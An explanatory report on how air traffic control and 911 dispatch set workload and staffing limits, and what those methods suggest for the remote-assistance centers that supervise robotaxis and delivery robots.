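# Air traffic control and emergency dispatch staffing limits as models for robot operations centers

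## Three jobs that watch over many things at once

Air traffic control keeps aircraft moving and a safe distance apart. Emergency dispatch answers calls for police, fire or medical help and sends crews. Both run from control rooms where a few people each deal with many aircraft, callers or crews in an hour. The authorities in charge have spent decades working out how much one person can take on before making mistakes, and they have used what they learned to set capacity rules, standards for how fast dispatchers must answer calls, limits on working hours and staffing targets.

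Robot companies now run similar rooms. Staff sit at screens, sometimes on another continent, and help robotaxis (taxis with no driver on board), self-driving trucks or delivery robots when the software cannot handle a situation alone. It is still unclear how many machines one person can safely oversee. The United States has no federal standard for this number, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Massachusetts Senator Edward J. Markey on seven self-driving companies he questioned in 2026.

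### An hour in each seat

A sector is a block of airspace for which one controller or a small team is responsible. The sector controller works at a radar display that shows each aircraft as a symbol labeled with its call sign, altitude and speed. When a controller takes over, a departing colleague describes the traffic already on the screen, and the new controller becomes responsible for all of it. A pilot arriving from the next sector checks in by radio. The controller compares that flight's path with all the others to see whether any aircraft will come too close (at cruising heights the usual minimum is five nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically). If there is a conflict, the controller tells one pilot to climb, turn or slow down, and listens while the pilot repeats the instruction. At the far edge of the sector, the controller passes the flight to the next one and gives the pilot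 a new radio frequency. Many flights need only a few sentences. An aircraft that stays silent for ten minutes still takes up some of the controller's attention, because its height and heading matter to every new arrival.

An American 911 center divides its work between a call-taker, who questions the caller, and a dispatcher, who sends and tracks the crews by radio. The call-taker's screen usually shows the caller's number and an estimated location. The call-taker asks where the emergency is and what has happened, and types the answers into a file that the dispatcher can read while the call continues. A call may last under a minute if a phone dialed by accident from a pocket, or it may last until an ambulance arrives while the call-taker coaches a frightened relative through chest compressions. When the call ends, the call-taker can take another. The dispatcher's work is more like an air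 traffic controller's, because the dispatcher tracks several crews at once and has to notice when one of them hasn't radioed in as expected.

The remote assistant's job is less familiar, and the best descriptions come from the letters that the seven companies sent to Markey. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks send a request when they meet something like an unusual road closure, and a specialist replies with information or advice, much as a dispatcher at a trucking firm helps a human driver. At Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, an agent logs in and joins a pool. Software matches each request with a free agent certified for that type of task, such as checking whether the cabin is clean or occupied, or finding a path around a blocked lane. The agent answers, the car's software uses or rejects the answer, and the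 agent returns to the pool, typically within seconds. The next request comes from a different car. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, says the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent has replied.

A separate Waymo group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions. Its members speak with riders and police, arrange towing and collect data for regulators. These tasks are longer and messier than approving a path.

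### Standing watch and answering on request

A controller is responsible for every aircraft in the sector all the time, including those that have asked for nothing, so the controller's load grows with the number of aircraft present. A call-taker is responsible only for the caller on the line, so the load depends on how many calls arrive and on the handling time, the average time one person spends on each call. The size of the town matters only because it affects the number of calls. Multiplying arrivals per hour by handling time in hours gives the offered load, measured in erlangs. For example, 120 calls an hour at 90 seconds each come to 3 erlangs, enough work to keep three people busy without pause.

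Robot operators may watch continuously or step in only when needed, depending on how the company organizes the work. Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery platform, has moved from the first arrangement to the second with its delivery robots. At first, operators had to watch every robot continuously, and one person could oversee two or three. The company then began assigning operators specific tasks only when a robot needed help, and it now says one person can oversee more than 20, as Lee (2026) reported in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. The reorganization doesn't explain the whole increase, since interventions per delivery also fell to about an eighth of their initial level. The service runs around one store in Seoul with a total fleet of 20-odd robots, so nobody has yet tested the upper limit there.

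The robots travel a little over 7,000 kilometers a month, and a person is still involved in 0.8 percent of that distance, or roughly 56 kilometers. At a walking pace of 4 kilometers an hour, that would be 14 hours of help over about 420 hours of service, not counting stops and thinking time. The operator is nearly idle by that measure, but the job could look quite different when judged by how many robots might need help at the same moment.

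The phrase "remote operator" also covers two degrees of control. In remote assistance, a person answers a robot's question or suggests a path while the robot controls its own movement. In remote driving, or teleoperation, the person controls the movement directly. Remote driving takes one person's full attention per vehicle until the drive ends, while a remote assistant can help many vehicles in turn.

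Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla's operators may do so as a last resort. Karen Steakley wrote for Tesla that they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

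Delay matters far more for remote driving than for advice. Markey's office cites research in which a 300-millisecond lag made remote driving dangerous, and notes that there is no comparable figure for assistance in research or regulation. But bad advice can still cause a bad maneuver. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo's safeguard is that the car's software can refuse unsafe suggestions, but it did not do so in this case.

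### Four kinds of limit

Staffing rules for such jobs limit four different quantities, and a rule for one does little to control the others.

The most obvious cap is on the number of things one person looks after at once, such as the aircraft in a sector. It protects memory and attention, and it makes most sense for a standing watch. Robot researchers estimate this number, which they call fan-out, from how long each robot can be left alone and how long it takes to help each one. China long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis and has since loosened the rule, according to a commentary reproduced in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. That account is secondhand, though the ratio is close to the one Baemin started with.

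A limit on the share of time a person spends busy works differently. It leaves slack for the unexpected and can apply to someone who handles one thing at a time. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. When the load is too high, it can add staff, shift sessions to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders, Christopher Nalevanko wrote for Zoox. Air traffic managers can similarly limit the load by holding aircraft on the ground, but a 911 center cannot limit the number of emergencies.

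An answer-time standard requires staff to answer a given share of calls within a given number of seconds. It protects callers but costs the employer money, because somebody must be free when a call arrives. None of the seven letters contains such a standard. McNamara said Waymo's average response takes "a matter of seconds", and Motional, another robotaxi developer, judges its agents partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Aurora says its truck must stay safe even if nobody replies, in which case it would carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Engineers call the stable stopped state at the end of such a maneuver a minimal risk condition. If every vehicle can reliably reach one in a harmless place, a slow answer causes little more than delay, and robot companies could use a looser standard than 911 centers do. I don't think a traffic lane is a harmless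 place to stop.

The remaining limit is on how long a person may work. The companies disclosed more about this, and their hours differ widely even though the jobs are much alike on paper. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, has shifts of 7 hours and 45 minutes and requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's typical shift includes 7.5 hours of active work in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. Waymo relies partly on its agents, who can log out when tired while the software reassigns their work.

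### What the companies have made public

The most useful staffing figure comes from Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (February 17, 2026), which reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but no agent watches 43 cars. Some of the cars are parked or charging at any moment, and the 70 agents include the Event Response Team.

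The same post allows a better calculation. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. That leaves at most 106 seconds of agent time per ride, even with no idle time. The fleet was also covering over four million miles a week, or about ten miles per ride, which takes far longer than 106 seconds in a city. So the agents cannot be driving the cars, which is consistent with the company's account. However, this average doesn't measure the workload in the worst ten minutes of the week, which a staffing standard is usually meant to cover.

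The fleet has grown since. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. There seems to be no newer count of agents. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need roughly 470 agents on duty. McNamara expects the number of agents needed to grow more slowly than the miles driven, because software improvements have been reducing requests per mile.

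Markey asked all seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often remote staff intervene, and none would say, so the number of requests per mile remains undisclosed. Waymo called the data a trade secret and argued that a raw count reveals little about how well the cars drive, since most requests resolve themselves. May Mobility objected that companies do not measure interventions in a standard way, so the numbers would mislead. Both objections have some merit if the purpose is to rank companies by how autonomous their cars are, which is largely how Markey's office frames it, but they are weaker if the purpose is to check staffing. A request count and a handling time together give the offered load, which anybody could then compare with the number of people on duty. Waymo already sorts its requests by city, time of day and projected trips to staff its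 centers. It also withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, in the same letter that gave the 70 agents and the fleet of over 3,000.

Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. The mix of problems has changed, but these percentages don't show whether the total has fallen.

Nearly all of these numbers describe robotaxis. Markey wrote only to companies with self-driving road vehicles, so the letters don't cover drones or humanoid robots. Baemin's count of robots per operator is one of the few for another kind of machine.

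### Advice on request, or the drone problem again

The companies argue that remote assistance works like a help desk. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers, the airline staff who help plan a flight's route and follow it from departure to arrival. Waymo's agents don't follow vehicles. They supply information when a car's software requests it, and the software decides what to do with it. Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit the program in 2025. After several days at one of Waymo's centers, the auditors confirmed that its practices matched an industry consortium's definition of remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving. The audit is decent evidence of what agents do on a normal day, but not of whether there are enough of them.

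Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, sees the early mistakes of military drone programs recurring with self-driving cars. As a doctoral student, she sat with drone crews in their trailers and studied how to improve remote supervision. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* lists the problems she says the military had: delayed communication, confusing controls, badly balanced workload, inadequate training and poor planning for emergencies. In one case, operators shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile. Supervising many drones overwhelmed people in a crisis and bored them in quiet hours until they became less alert. She expects the same problems with robotaxi staff.

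In a 2026 *Physics Today* Q&A, Cummings described an experiment that measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving. On average, it dropped after about 20 minutes, even though the participants were in charge of the car. That is a warning for anyone who has to watch continuously, as Baemin's operators once did. It applies less clearly to an agent who gets a new question every minute or so, and Waymo will not disclose how often its agents get one.

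Cummings's example of delay is harder to dismiss. A Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video feed, but the real light had already turned red. She would like operators to be closer to the cars. That would help a little, since Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds from its American centers and 250 from those abroad. But an operator also needs seconds to look and reply, and the light can change in that time wherever the operator sits. So the car has to check the advice against the road at the moment it moves.

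The larger disagreement is about staffing for days when many cars need help at once. Cummings says that self-driving cars have remote operators "babysitting them", and points to the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for remote staff. An operations center can work like a help desk on most days and still need the staffing of an emergency service on a few. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate the industry's practices and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

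## How many aircraft fit in a sector: the 36-second rule and its replacement

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, gives every sector a number called the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP). When the national traffic computer predicts more aircraft in a sector than its MAP, it warns managers of a possible overload. For more than two decades, the FAA derived the MAP only from the average time aircraft spent in the sector.

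### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

The FAA assumed that each aircraft takes 36 seconds of a controller's time while it is in the sector. Staff measured crossing times on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. and divided the average, in seconds, by 36. *Traffic Management Model for Determining Sector Capacity*, a set of training slides from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, gives an example. An observer counts 20 flights in 15 minutes, which together spend 120 minutes in the sector. The average is 6 minutes, or 360 seconds, and dividing by 36 gives a capacity of 10 aircraft. Managers then raise or lower this number for local conditions such as terrain, military airspace or a lot of climbing traffic.

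The division gives the number of aircraft at which work arrives as fast as one controller can do it. With ten aircraft in the sector, each staying 360 seconds, one leaves and another arrives every 36 seconds on average. Each arrival brings 36 seconds of work, so the controller is fully occupied. With an eleventh aircraft, the controller would start to fall behind.

The 10 is a count of aircraft present at the same moment. ICAO's slides call it the value for each 15-minute period, which is easy to misread as a count of all flights in those 15 minutes. The sector in the example took 20 flights in 15 minutes but had only about eight on the screen at once.

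The FAA published the results as a table in its order for air traffic facilities, *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014). The middle row below shows the plain division for comparison.

| Average minutes in the sector | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds divided by 36 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 20 or more |
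| MAP value | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

The table follows the formula for crossings shorter than 12 minutes and caps the number at 18 aircraft for longer ones. A facility could raise or lower its baseline by up to three aircraft. A bigger change needed the agreement of the traffic managers and of representatives of the controllers' area.

FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, a 2025 slide deck, derives the 36 seconds from an assumption that sectors work best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes, which is one aircraft every 36 seconds. Vern Payne, who answered questions about the FAA's methods at a June 2025 meeting, said the number came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches, according to the written answers in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025). Both accounts could be true, but only the stopwatch measurements would be evidence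 of how long the work takes.

### What the alert sets off

A controller whose sector has reached its MAP may still accept the next aircraft. The FAA describes the MAP as a trigger for notifying staff that efficiency may suffer.

The warning goes mostly to traffic managers, who watch flows of aircraft and do not talk to pilots. FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, the order in force in June 2026, requires them to set the system to look at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. When a red alert appears, they analyze the period, then tell the affected controllers' area what to expect and what they recommend. For a yellow alert, they must notify the area only if their analysis shows that abnormal operations will degrade the service. They log each red alert, with the staffing at the time and whether sectors were combined, and keep the log for 45 days. The log has an entry for "Action,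 if any, to be taken", so they may take no action.

If a sector triggers an alert at the same time every day, the facility has to study the cause and recommend a remedy, such as redrawing the sector, spreading the traffic over other routes or asking airlines to adjust. A facility that cannot fix the problem itself passes it to a regional office.

In 2014 the alert system also flagged a whole 15-minute block if the predicted count for any one minute exceeded the sector's MAP, as *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) explained. Traffic managers had complained that one busy minute is a poor measure of 15 minutes' work, that a change of one or two flights could make an alert flicker on and off, and that the blocks began and ended at arbitrary times. The paper proposed starting an alert only when at least three overloaded minutes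 fell close together, and ending it after three normal minutes in a row. In a test on an hour of real predictions for a sector with a MAP of 15, the existing system flagged all 60 minutes and the proposed rule flagged 23.

### Ten aircraft in a line

Ten aircraft converging from different directions are much harder to manage than ten following one another along the same route, but the 36-second rule gives both groups the same limit if they take equally long to cross the sector. Afshar (2016), writing for the FAA's own performance office, noted that critics had called the MAP too simplistic for a decade.

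The most useful criticism came with an alternative. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and NASA, Welch, Andrews and colleagues, in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, started from the controller's tasks. Multiply how often a task occurs by how long it takes, and the result is the share of the controller's time that the task uses. Adding up all the tasks gives the workload, G:

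G = Σ τⱼ λⱼ

Here τⱼ is the time needed for task j and λⱼ is how often it occurs. Welch and colleagues sorted the work into four groups. Background tasks, such as checking the weather, take the same time however many aircraft there are. Transition tasks happen once per crossing and include accepting the aircraft and the first radio call. Recurring tasks, such as scanning, come round again and again while the aircraft is in the sector. Conflict tasks arise when two aircraft are heading too close to each other. With N aircraft present, the sum becomes:

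G = G_b + τ_t N/T + τ_r N/P + τ_c B N(N + 1)/Q

T is the crossing time, P the interval between recurring tasks, and Q the volume of the sector. B combines the separation minimum with the speed at which aircraft approach each other. The last term is the important one because conflicts involve pairs of aircraft, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the traffic.

Welch and colleagues give the example of a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that takes 20 minutes to cross. With eight aircraft, the four terms take up about 10, 10, 5 and 10 percent of the controller's time, or 35 percent in total. With 16 aircraft, they take up about 10, 20, 11 and 38 percent, or 79 percent. Doubling the traffic more than doubles the work, and nearly all the excess comes from conflicts. Welch and colleagues set the limit at 80 percent because controllers in 1970s simulations had reported that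 a sector was full at about that point.

In a 2008 follow-up, *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity*, Welch, Andrews and colleagues argued that the MAP covered only the work of moving aircraft from one sector to the next. They said it was therefore too high for small sectors, where aircraft are close together, and that the cap of 18 made it too low for many large ones. They also showed that if a sector is full when the controller is 80 percent busy, the slope of the FAA's table corresponds to 28 seconds of work per aircraft, the same figure as their own fit to traffic data. The old 36 seconds may therefore have included a margin of about a fifth, although the FAA's formula has no explicit margin.

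The evidence for their model as an upper bound is decent. They fitted it to the busiest observed moments in 425 blocks of airspace in the northeastern United States, and only six had peaks more than two aircraft above the prediction. Another 224 had peaks more than two below it, but the researchers attributed those to low demand or other constraints and did not count them as errors. Their estimate of the time a conflict takes also fell from 104 seconds to 62 as they added details to the model, so the individual task times are less reliable than the total. When they compared the model and the MAP with one day's peaks in 25 New York sectors, the two got identical scores.

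### Past the limit in a simulator

Fitting peak traffic counts can show how much traffic controllers have handled, but not what happens if it keeps rising. Researchers from NASA and the FAA tested that in a simulation at the FAA's technical center in New Jersey in late 2006 and early 2007, and published the results in 2008. Twelve controllers from busy centers worked a fictional sector with a MAP of 21. Each run began with five aircraft and could reach 50. The controllers had to stop the run when they felt they had reached their limit, and they rated their workload from 1 to 10 every two minutes.

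Most runs ended with more than 21 aircraft on the screen. The researchers then built a complexity score from measures such as how tightly packed the aircraft were, how much their speeds varied and how many were near the sector's edge. The score accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the controllers' ratings. A model using the number of aircraft instead accounted for 65 percent, so a plain count is a fair guide to workload but a weaker one.

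When complexity was below 4 on the ten-point scale, no controller lost separation, which in this study meant letting two aircraft come within three nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. The average count in that range reached about 24 aircraft, three more than the limit. Losses began at a score of 4, and many came at 5 and above. The same controllers could therefore safely exceed the limit in simple traffic but make dangerous errors in complex traffic.

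The results do not show that the limit was merely too cautious. The score at the MAP averaged about 5, within the range where separation losses occurred. The controllers also worked an unfamiliar sector, in some runs with new displays, and the researchers thought this might have contributed to the errors. Stopping points varied a lot, and a few controllers stopped below 21 aircraft, apparently because they expected problems.

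### What replaced the rule

The FAA changed its method a decade later in a notice, *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), which took effect on November 26, 2018. It amended its standing order on February 28, 2019. The FAA acknowledged that the old method, which it dated to 1995, ignored differences in workload and complexity between sectors and how they change over time. The old method also covered only single sectors, although one controller often works several at once in quiet hours. Tower positions can be combined too; one controller was covering two when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025.

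The replacement came from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA. MITRE had been developing a task-based model of sector capacity since the early 2000s, according to a National Academies review. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes the field and laboratory work MITRE used to calibrate the model and check how many of the controller's tasks it covered. The order in force in June 2026 no longer includes the table of crossing times and still calls for a "workload-based model collaboratively developed at the national level".

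The FAA's slides set out how the new method works. Analysts list the radar controller's tasks, including accepting and handing off aircraft, changing altitudes, scanning, coordinating with neighboring sectors, keeping aircraft apart and delaying them. They estimate a time for each task and add up the times over every 15-minute window of the day, with a new window starting each minute. They set the ceiling at 90 percent, or 810 of the 900 seconds. Then they sort the sector's traffic into patterns and give each one an alert value, the highest count observed for that pattern. The slides show the following example:

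| Traffic pattern | Work of keeping aircraft apart | Alert value | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing or descending | Low | 19 | 41% |
| Cruising | Low | 22 | 32.4% |
| Delays with climbing or descending | Low | 21 | 12.8% |
| Delays | Low | 18 | 5.6% |
| Climbing or descending | High | 18 | 5.2% |
| Delays | High | 17 | 1.4% |
| Cruising | High | 19 | 0.8% |
| Delays with climbing or descending | High | 17 | 0.5% |

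Multiplying each alert value by its share of the time and adding the results gives 20, which becomes the sector's MAP. Controllers and managers can adjust this number based on experience and lower it during storms or equipment failures. According to Payne, the FAA uses a full year of data and calculates separate values for common combinations of sectors.

This clearly improves on using one number for every aircraft, but the averaging brings back some of the old problem. In the example, patterns with an alert value below 20 account for about 54 percent of the time, and during them the MAP is higher than the traffic justifies. The excess is usually one aircraft, but it reaches three in the rare periods when delays coincide with a lot of separation work, which is when a warning would be most useful.

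### How busy is too busy

European planners also add up task times, but they set a lower limit. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes how Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, does this. A simulator runs a day of traffic through a sector, and planners treat the sector as full when the controller's recorded work reaches 70 percent of the time, or 42 minutes in an hour. The other 30 percent is for recovery and for work that doesn't break down into separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. Planners call a load of 54 to 69 percent heavy. At least two working controllers from each unit take part in the study.

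When Eurocontrol first developed the method, it arrived at 70 percent by adjusting the simulator's logic alongside simulations with real controllers. The figure is therefore a calibrated convention, and Russo gave no accident or error rates to support it. Other authorities use similar numbers. The ICAO's *Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport and Airspace Capacity*, a draft for the Asia-Pacific region, gives 70 to 80 percent as a typical threshold and says no universal rule for capacity exists.

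Brazilian planners estimate how many aircraft fit in a sector by multiplying the crossing time by the share of the controller's time that is available, then dividing by the time spent talking to each aircraft. In the FAA's example of this method, aircraft take 12 minutes to cross, 60 percent of the controller's time is available, and each aircraft needs six radio exchanges of nine seconds. That gives 0.6 × 720 / 54, or eight aircraft. The old American table, based on different assumptions, allowed 18 for the same crossing time.

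When someone asked why the FAA accepts 90 percent when others use about 60, Payne credited American automation, which relieves controllers of chores such as coordinating flight plans and leaves them more time for keeping aircraft apart. This isn't fully convincing, because the calculation already counts the time automation saves on each aircraft, and that saving doesn't mean a person can safely be busy for more of the hour. A better explanation may be that the lists of tasks differ. The FAA counts scanning as work, while Eurocontrol leaves general monitoring in the unrecorded 30 percent, so the FAA's 90 percent and Eurocontrol's 70 percent could allow much the same traffic. Anyone who uses one of these percentages for robot supervisors has to use the same list of tasks.

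### The same division for robots

Robot researchers arrived at nearly the same formula on their own. Missy Cummings, the critic of robotaxi staffing, worked on it at MIT. In their paper on drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used two quantities from earlier work on ground robots. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a set level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to bring it back up. The number of robots one person can handle, the fan-out, is:

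Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a robot can run alone for 324 seconds and then needs 36 seconds of attention. Its full cycle is 360 seconds, so one operator can handle 360 / 36 = 10 robots, the same number as in ICAO's example. An aircraft that crosses a sector in six minutes and takes 36 seconds of work also needs no attention for the other 324 seconds. The old MAP was a fan-out calculation that used the crossing time as the full cycle.

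The two formulas also share a weakness, since both give ten only if the person is never idle and no two robots ever need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell corrected for this by adding a waiting time (WT):

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits an average of 36 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5. Robots wait partly because the operator is busy with other robots and partly because the operator has not noticed that they need help.

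They measured these waits with 12 people, most of them students or military personnel, who each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The sessions had either 7 or 13 events that forced a change of plan. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest when the software armed and fired on its own unless the operator vetoed it. Failure to notice accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. The effect is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are not very reliable because only three people used each version of the software. The task, firing weapons on a schedule, was also very different from delivering food.

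Cummings and Mitchell also cited several studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time, the same figure that Eurocontrol uses. A 70 percent cap reduces the number of robots in the ten-robot example to seven.

The noticing delay should be much shorter for a robotaxi agent, because the car requests help. But if a robot doesn't detect its own problem, it sends no request, and a person who isn't watching it is unlikely to notice. An aircraft in a sector always has a controller who is supposed to be watching it.

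### Borders, forecasts and a way to hold traffic back

In one respect, the 36-second division suits robots better than it suited aircraft. Welch's model includes a term that grows with the square of the traffic because aircraft in the same airspace get in each other's way. Delivery robots on different streets mostly don't, so doubling the number of robots should roughly double the work. This doesn't hold when robots share a bottleneck, such as a warehouse aisle or a blocked junction where several robotaxis get stuck.

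It is harder to find a robot equivalent of the sector. A sector has fixed borders, so its crossing times stay fairly stable and the FAA can learn what traffic is typical there from a year of records. Baemin's delivery service around one store in Seoul is a close equivalent. Waymo's agents have no territory, so a cap on the share of time they are busy would fit their work better than a cap on cars per agent.

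Neglect time also changes much faster than crossing time, because it depends on the robot's software and the streets it works on. Payne said the FAA reviews a sector's capacity after any significant change in procedures, airspace or equipment, and sometimes has to use estimates until it has enough data. A robot company that followed this practice would recalculate its limit after each major software release and each move to a new city. It could also start with a low limit, as European managers did when they opened a new high-altitude sector over Luxembourg. They first held it to 75 percent of capacity, or 45 aircraft an hour and no more than nine at once, and kept the restriction for a while even though the controllers soon said they could take more.

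Air traffic control's approach to forecasting applies only partly to robot operations centers. The FAA's system predicts the traffic in each sector up to four hours ahead, and supervisors use the prediction to decide which sectors to open. Waymo also forecasts its requests. But every aircraft that enters a sector creates some work for controllers, so a forecast of aircraft is also a forecast of work. A robotaxi may cross a city without needing any help, and the events that lead to requests, such as a burst water main, are much harder to predict than the number of cars on the road at 6 p.m.

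When the forecast shows an overload, air traffic managers can add controllers or hold back traffic. Adding controllers usually means splitting the sector. In January 2025 the Jacksonville center in Florida divided an overloaded sector horizontally at about 37,000 feet. The old sector had a peak capacity of 21 aircraft, and the two new ones have 20 and 21, according to the FAA. The extra capacity requires another controller on a separate radio frequency. Payne said the FAA staffs each shift so that it can open every sector the normal peak requires, with a reserve for breaks and training. A robot company can add an agent to a pool without redrawing borders, but only if a trained person is available.

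Holding traffic back delays flights, and European regulators set targets for this kind of delay that tighten from 0.9 minutes per flight in 2025 to 0.5 in 2028, according to ICAO's *The need for ATFM* (air traffic flow management). Limits on traffic can also last for months. The FAA proposed capping Newark's airport at 72 takeoffs and landings an hour through October 2026, partly because of staffing shortages, according to FLYING's *FAA Proposes Extending Limit on Newark Operations*.

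A robotaxi company can hold back traffic more easily than the FAA because it owns the fleet and can stop offering rides, as Zoox can when its remote staff are too busy. An aircraft held at its departure gate is safe and adds no traffic to the sector ahead. A robotaxi in its depot is just as harmless, but one already carrying a passenger can only wait in the street. To keep its staff from being overloaded, the company therefore has to hold cars back before requests for help arrive, which means acting on a weaker forecast than the FAA's.

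The person answering the requests probably shouldn't be the one who makes that decision. In the drone experiment, operators could ask to postpone a target's deadline to spread out their work, and some had software that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested such changes. In the harder sessions, these operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and their queues grew longer than those of operators whose software displayed the same timeline without advice. The FAA leaves this job to traffic managers, who don't separate aircraft themselves and lose no fares when they delay a flight, whereas a robotaxi company loses money on every ride it refuses. A regulator could at least require the company to log each predicted overload and its response, as the FAA's managers must do for every red alert.

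## Asking controllers how loaded they are, and asking robot supervisors the same

Timing a controller's tasks captures only the work an observer can see. A controller comparing two flight paths may be working hard without touching a key or speaking on the radio. Researchers try to measure this hidden work by asking controllers about it. They either interrupt them with a workload probe, a short prompt for an immediate rating, or give them a questionnaire afterward.

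### Five keys, ten buttons, six scales

The simplest probe is the Instantaneous Self-Assessment scale (ISA). Each working position has a special keyboard with five keys. Every few minutes a small light comes on, and the controller presses the key that fits the moment. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, a short guide to the method, defines the keys roughly as follows:

| Key | Workload | Spare capacity | State of the work |
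|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very high | None | Falling behind and losing the overall picture |
| 4 | High | Very little | Less important jobs slip; the controller couldn't keep this up for long |
| 3 | Fair | Some | Busy, but in control and able to go on like this |
| 2 | Low | Ample | Handling traffic less than half the time |
| 1 | Low | Very much | Nothing to do, and a little bored |

In the FAA's Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), controllers rate their workload once a minute. When a clock at the bottom of the radar display starts to blink, the controller presses one of ten buttons, from 1 (very easy, with every task finished) to 10 (very hard, with some tasks left undone). Researchers average the ratings over 15 minutes or a whole run. Stein introduced the method in *Air Traffic Controller Workload* (1985), assuming that people experience workload as a whole and can report it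 accurately with a single number.

The NASA Task Load Index (TLX) assumes instead that workload has separate parts. After a task, the person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A high rating for performance means the person thinks the work went badly, so a low score is good on all six scales. In the original version, people also judged which scales mattered most for the task, and researchers weighted the ratings accordingly. Many researchers now skip the weights and take a plain average. Hart and Staveland developed the index at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Nearly a tenth of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, relied on it, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026).

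### Stein's ten controllers

Stein tested ATWIT on ten volunteer controllers, with a median of 15 years' experience, from a large center in the eastern United States that handles cruising traffic. Each practiced on a simulated sector for at least six hours, then worked six one-hour runs, two at each of three levels of difficulty, in an order that varied from person to person. The harder runs had more aircraft, conflicts, turns, altitude changes and restricted airspace. Two other air traffic specialists sat on either side of the controller and gave their own ratings every 15 minutes. The table adds the two observers' ratings together, so their scales run from 2 to 20.

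| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned average number of aircraft | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Actual average | 4.78 | 8.68 | 10.50 |
| Controllers' rating of their own workload (1–10) | 3.14 | 5.88 | 8.01 |
| Observers' rating of workload (2–20) | 4.31 | 12.08 | 16.19 |
| Observers' rating of effectiveness (2–20) | 19.20 | 18.41 | 17.21 |

The heavy runs fell well short of 15 aircraft, probably in part because controllers were free to refuse new ones.

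The ratings rose with the traffic, and their correlation with the number of aircraft was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they also picked up something that the count missed. In three of the eight quarter-hours that Stein compared, the medium and heavy runs had statistically indistinguishable numbers of aircraft, and the controllers still rated the heavy run as harder. Three measures, of how tightly the aircraft were bunched, how many the controller handed on to other sectors and how many changes of heading there were, together explained about 72 percent of the variation in the ratings. (Stein's summary puts it at about 85 percent, but 0.85 is the correlation, and it has to be squared.)

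A rating every minute also shows when the load built up. In the first set of heavy runs, the average rating rose from 5.8 in the first 15 minutes to 9.5 in the last 15. A questionnaire after the run would have produced one number for the whole hour.

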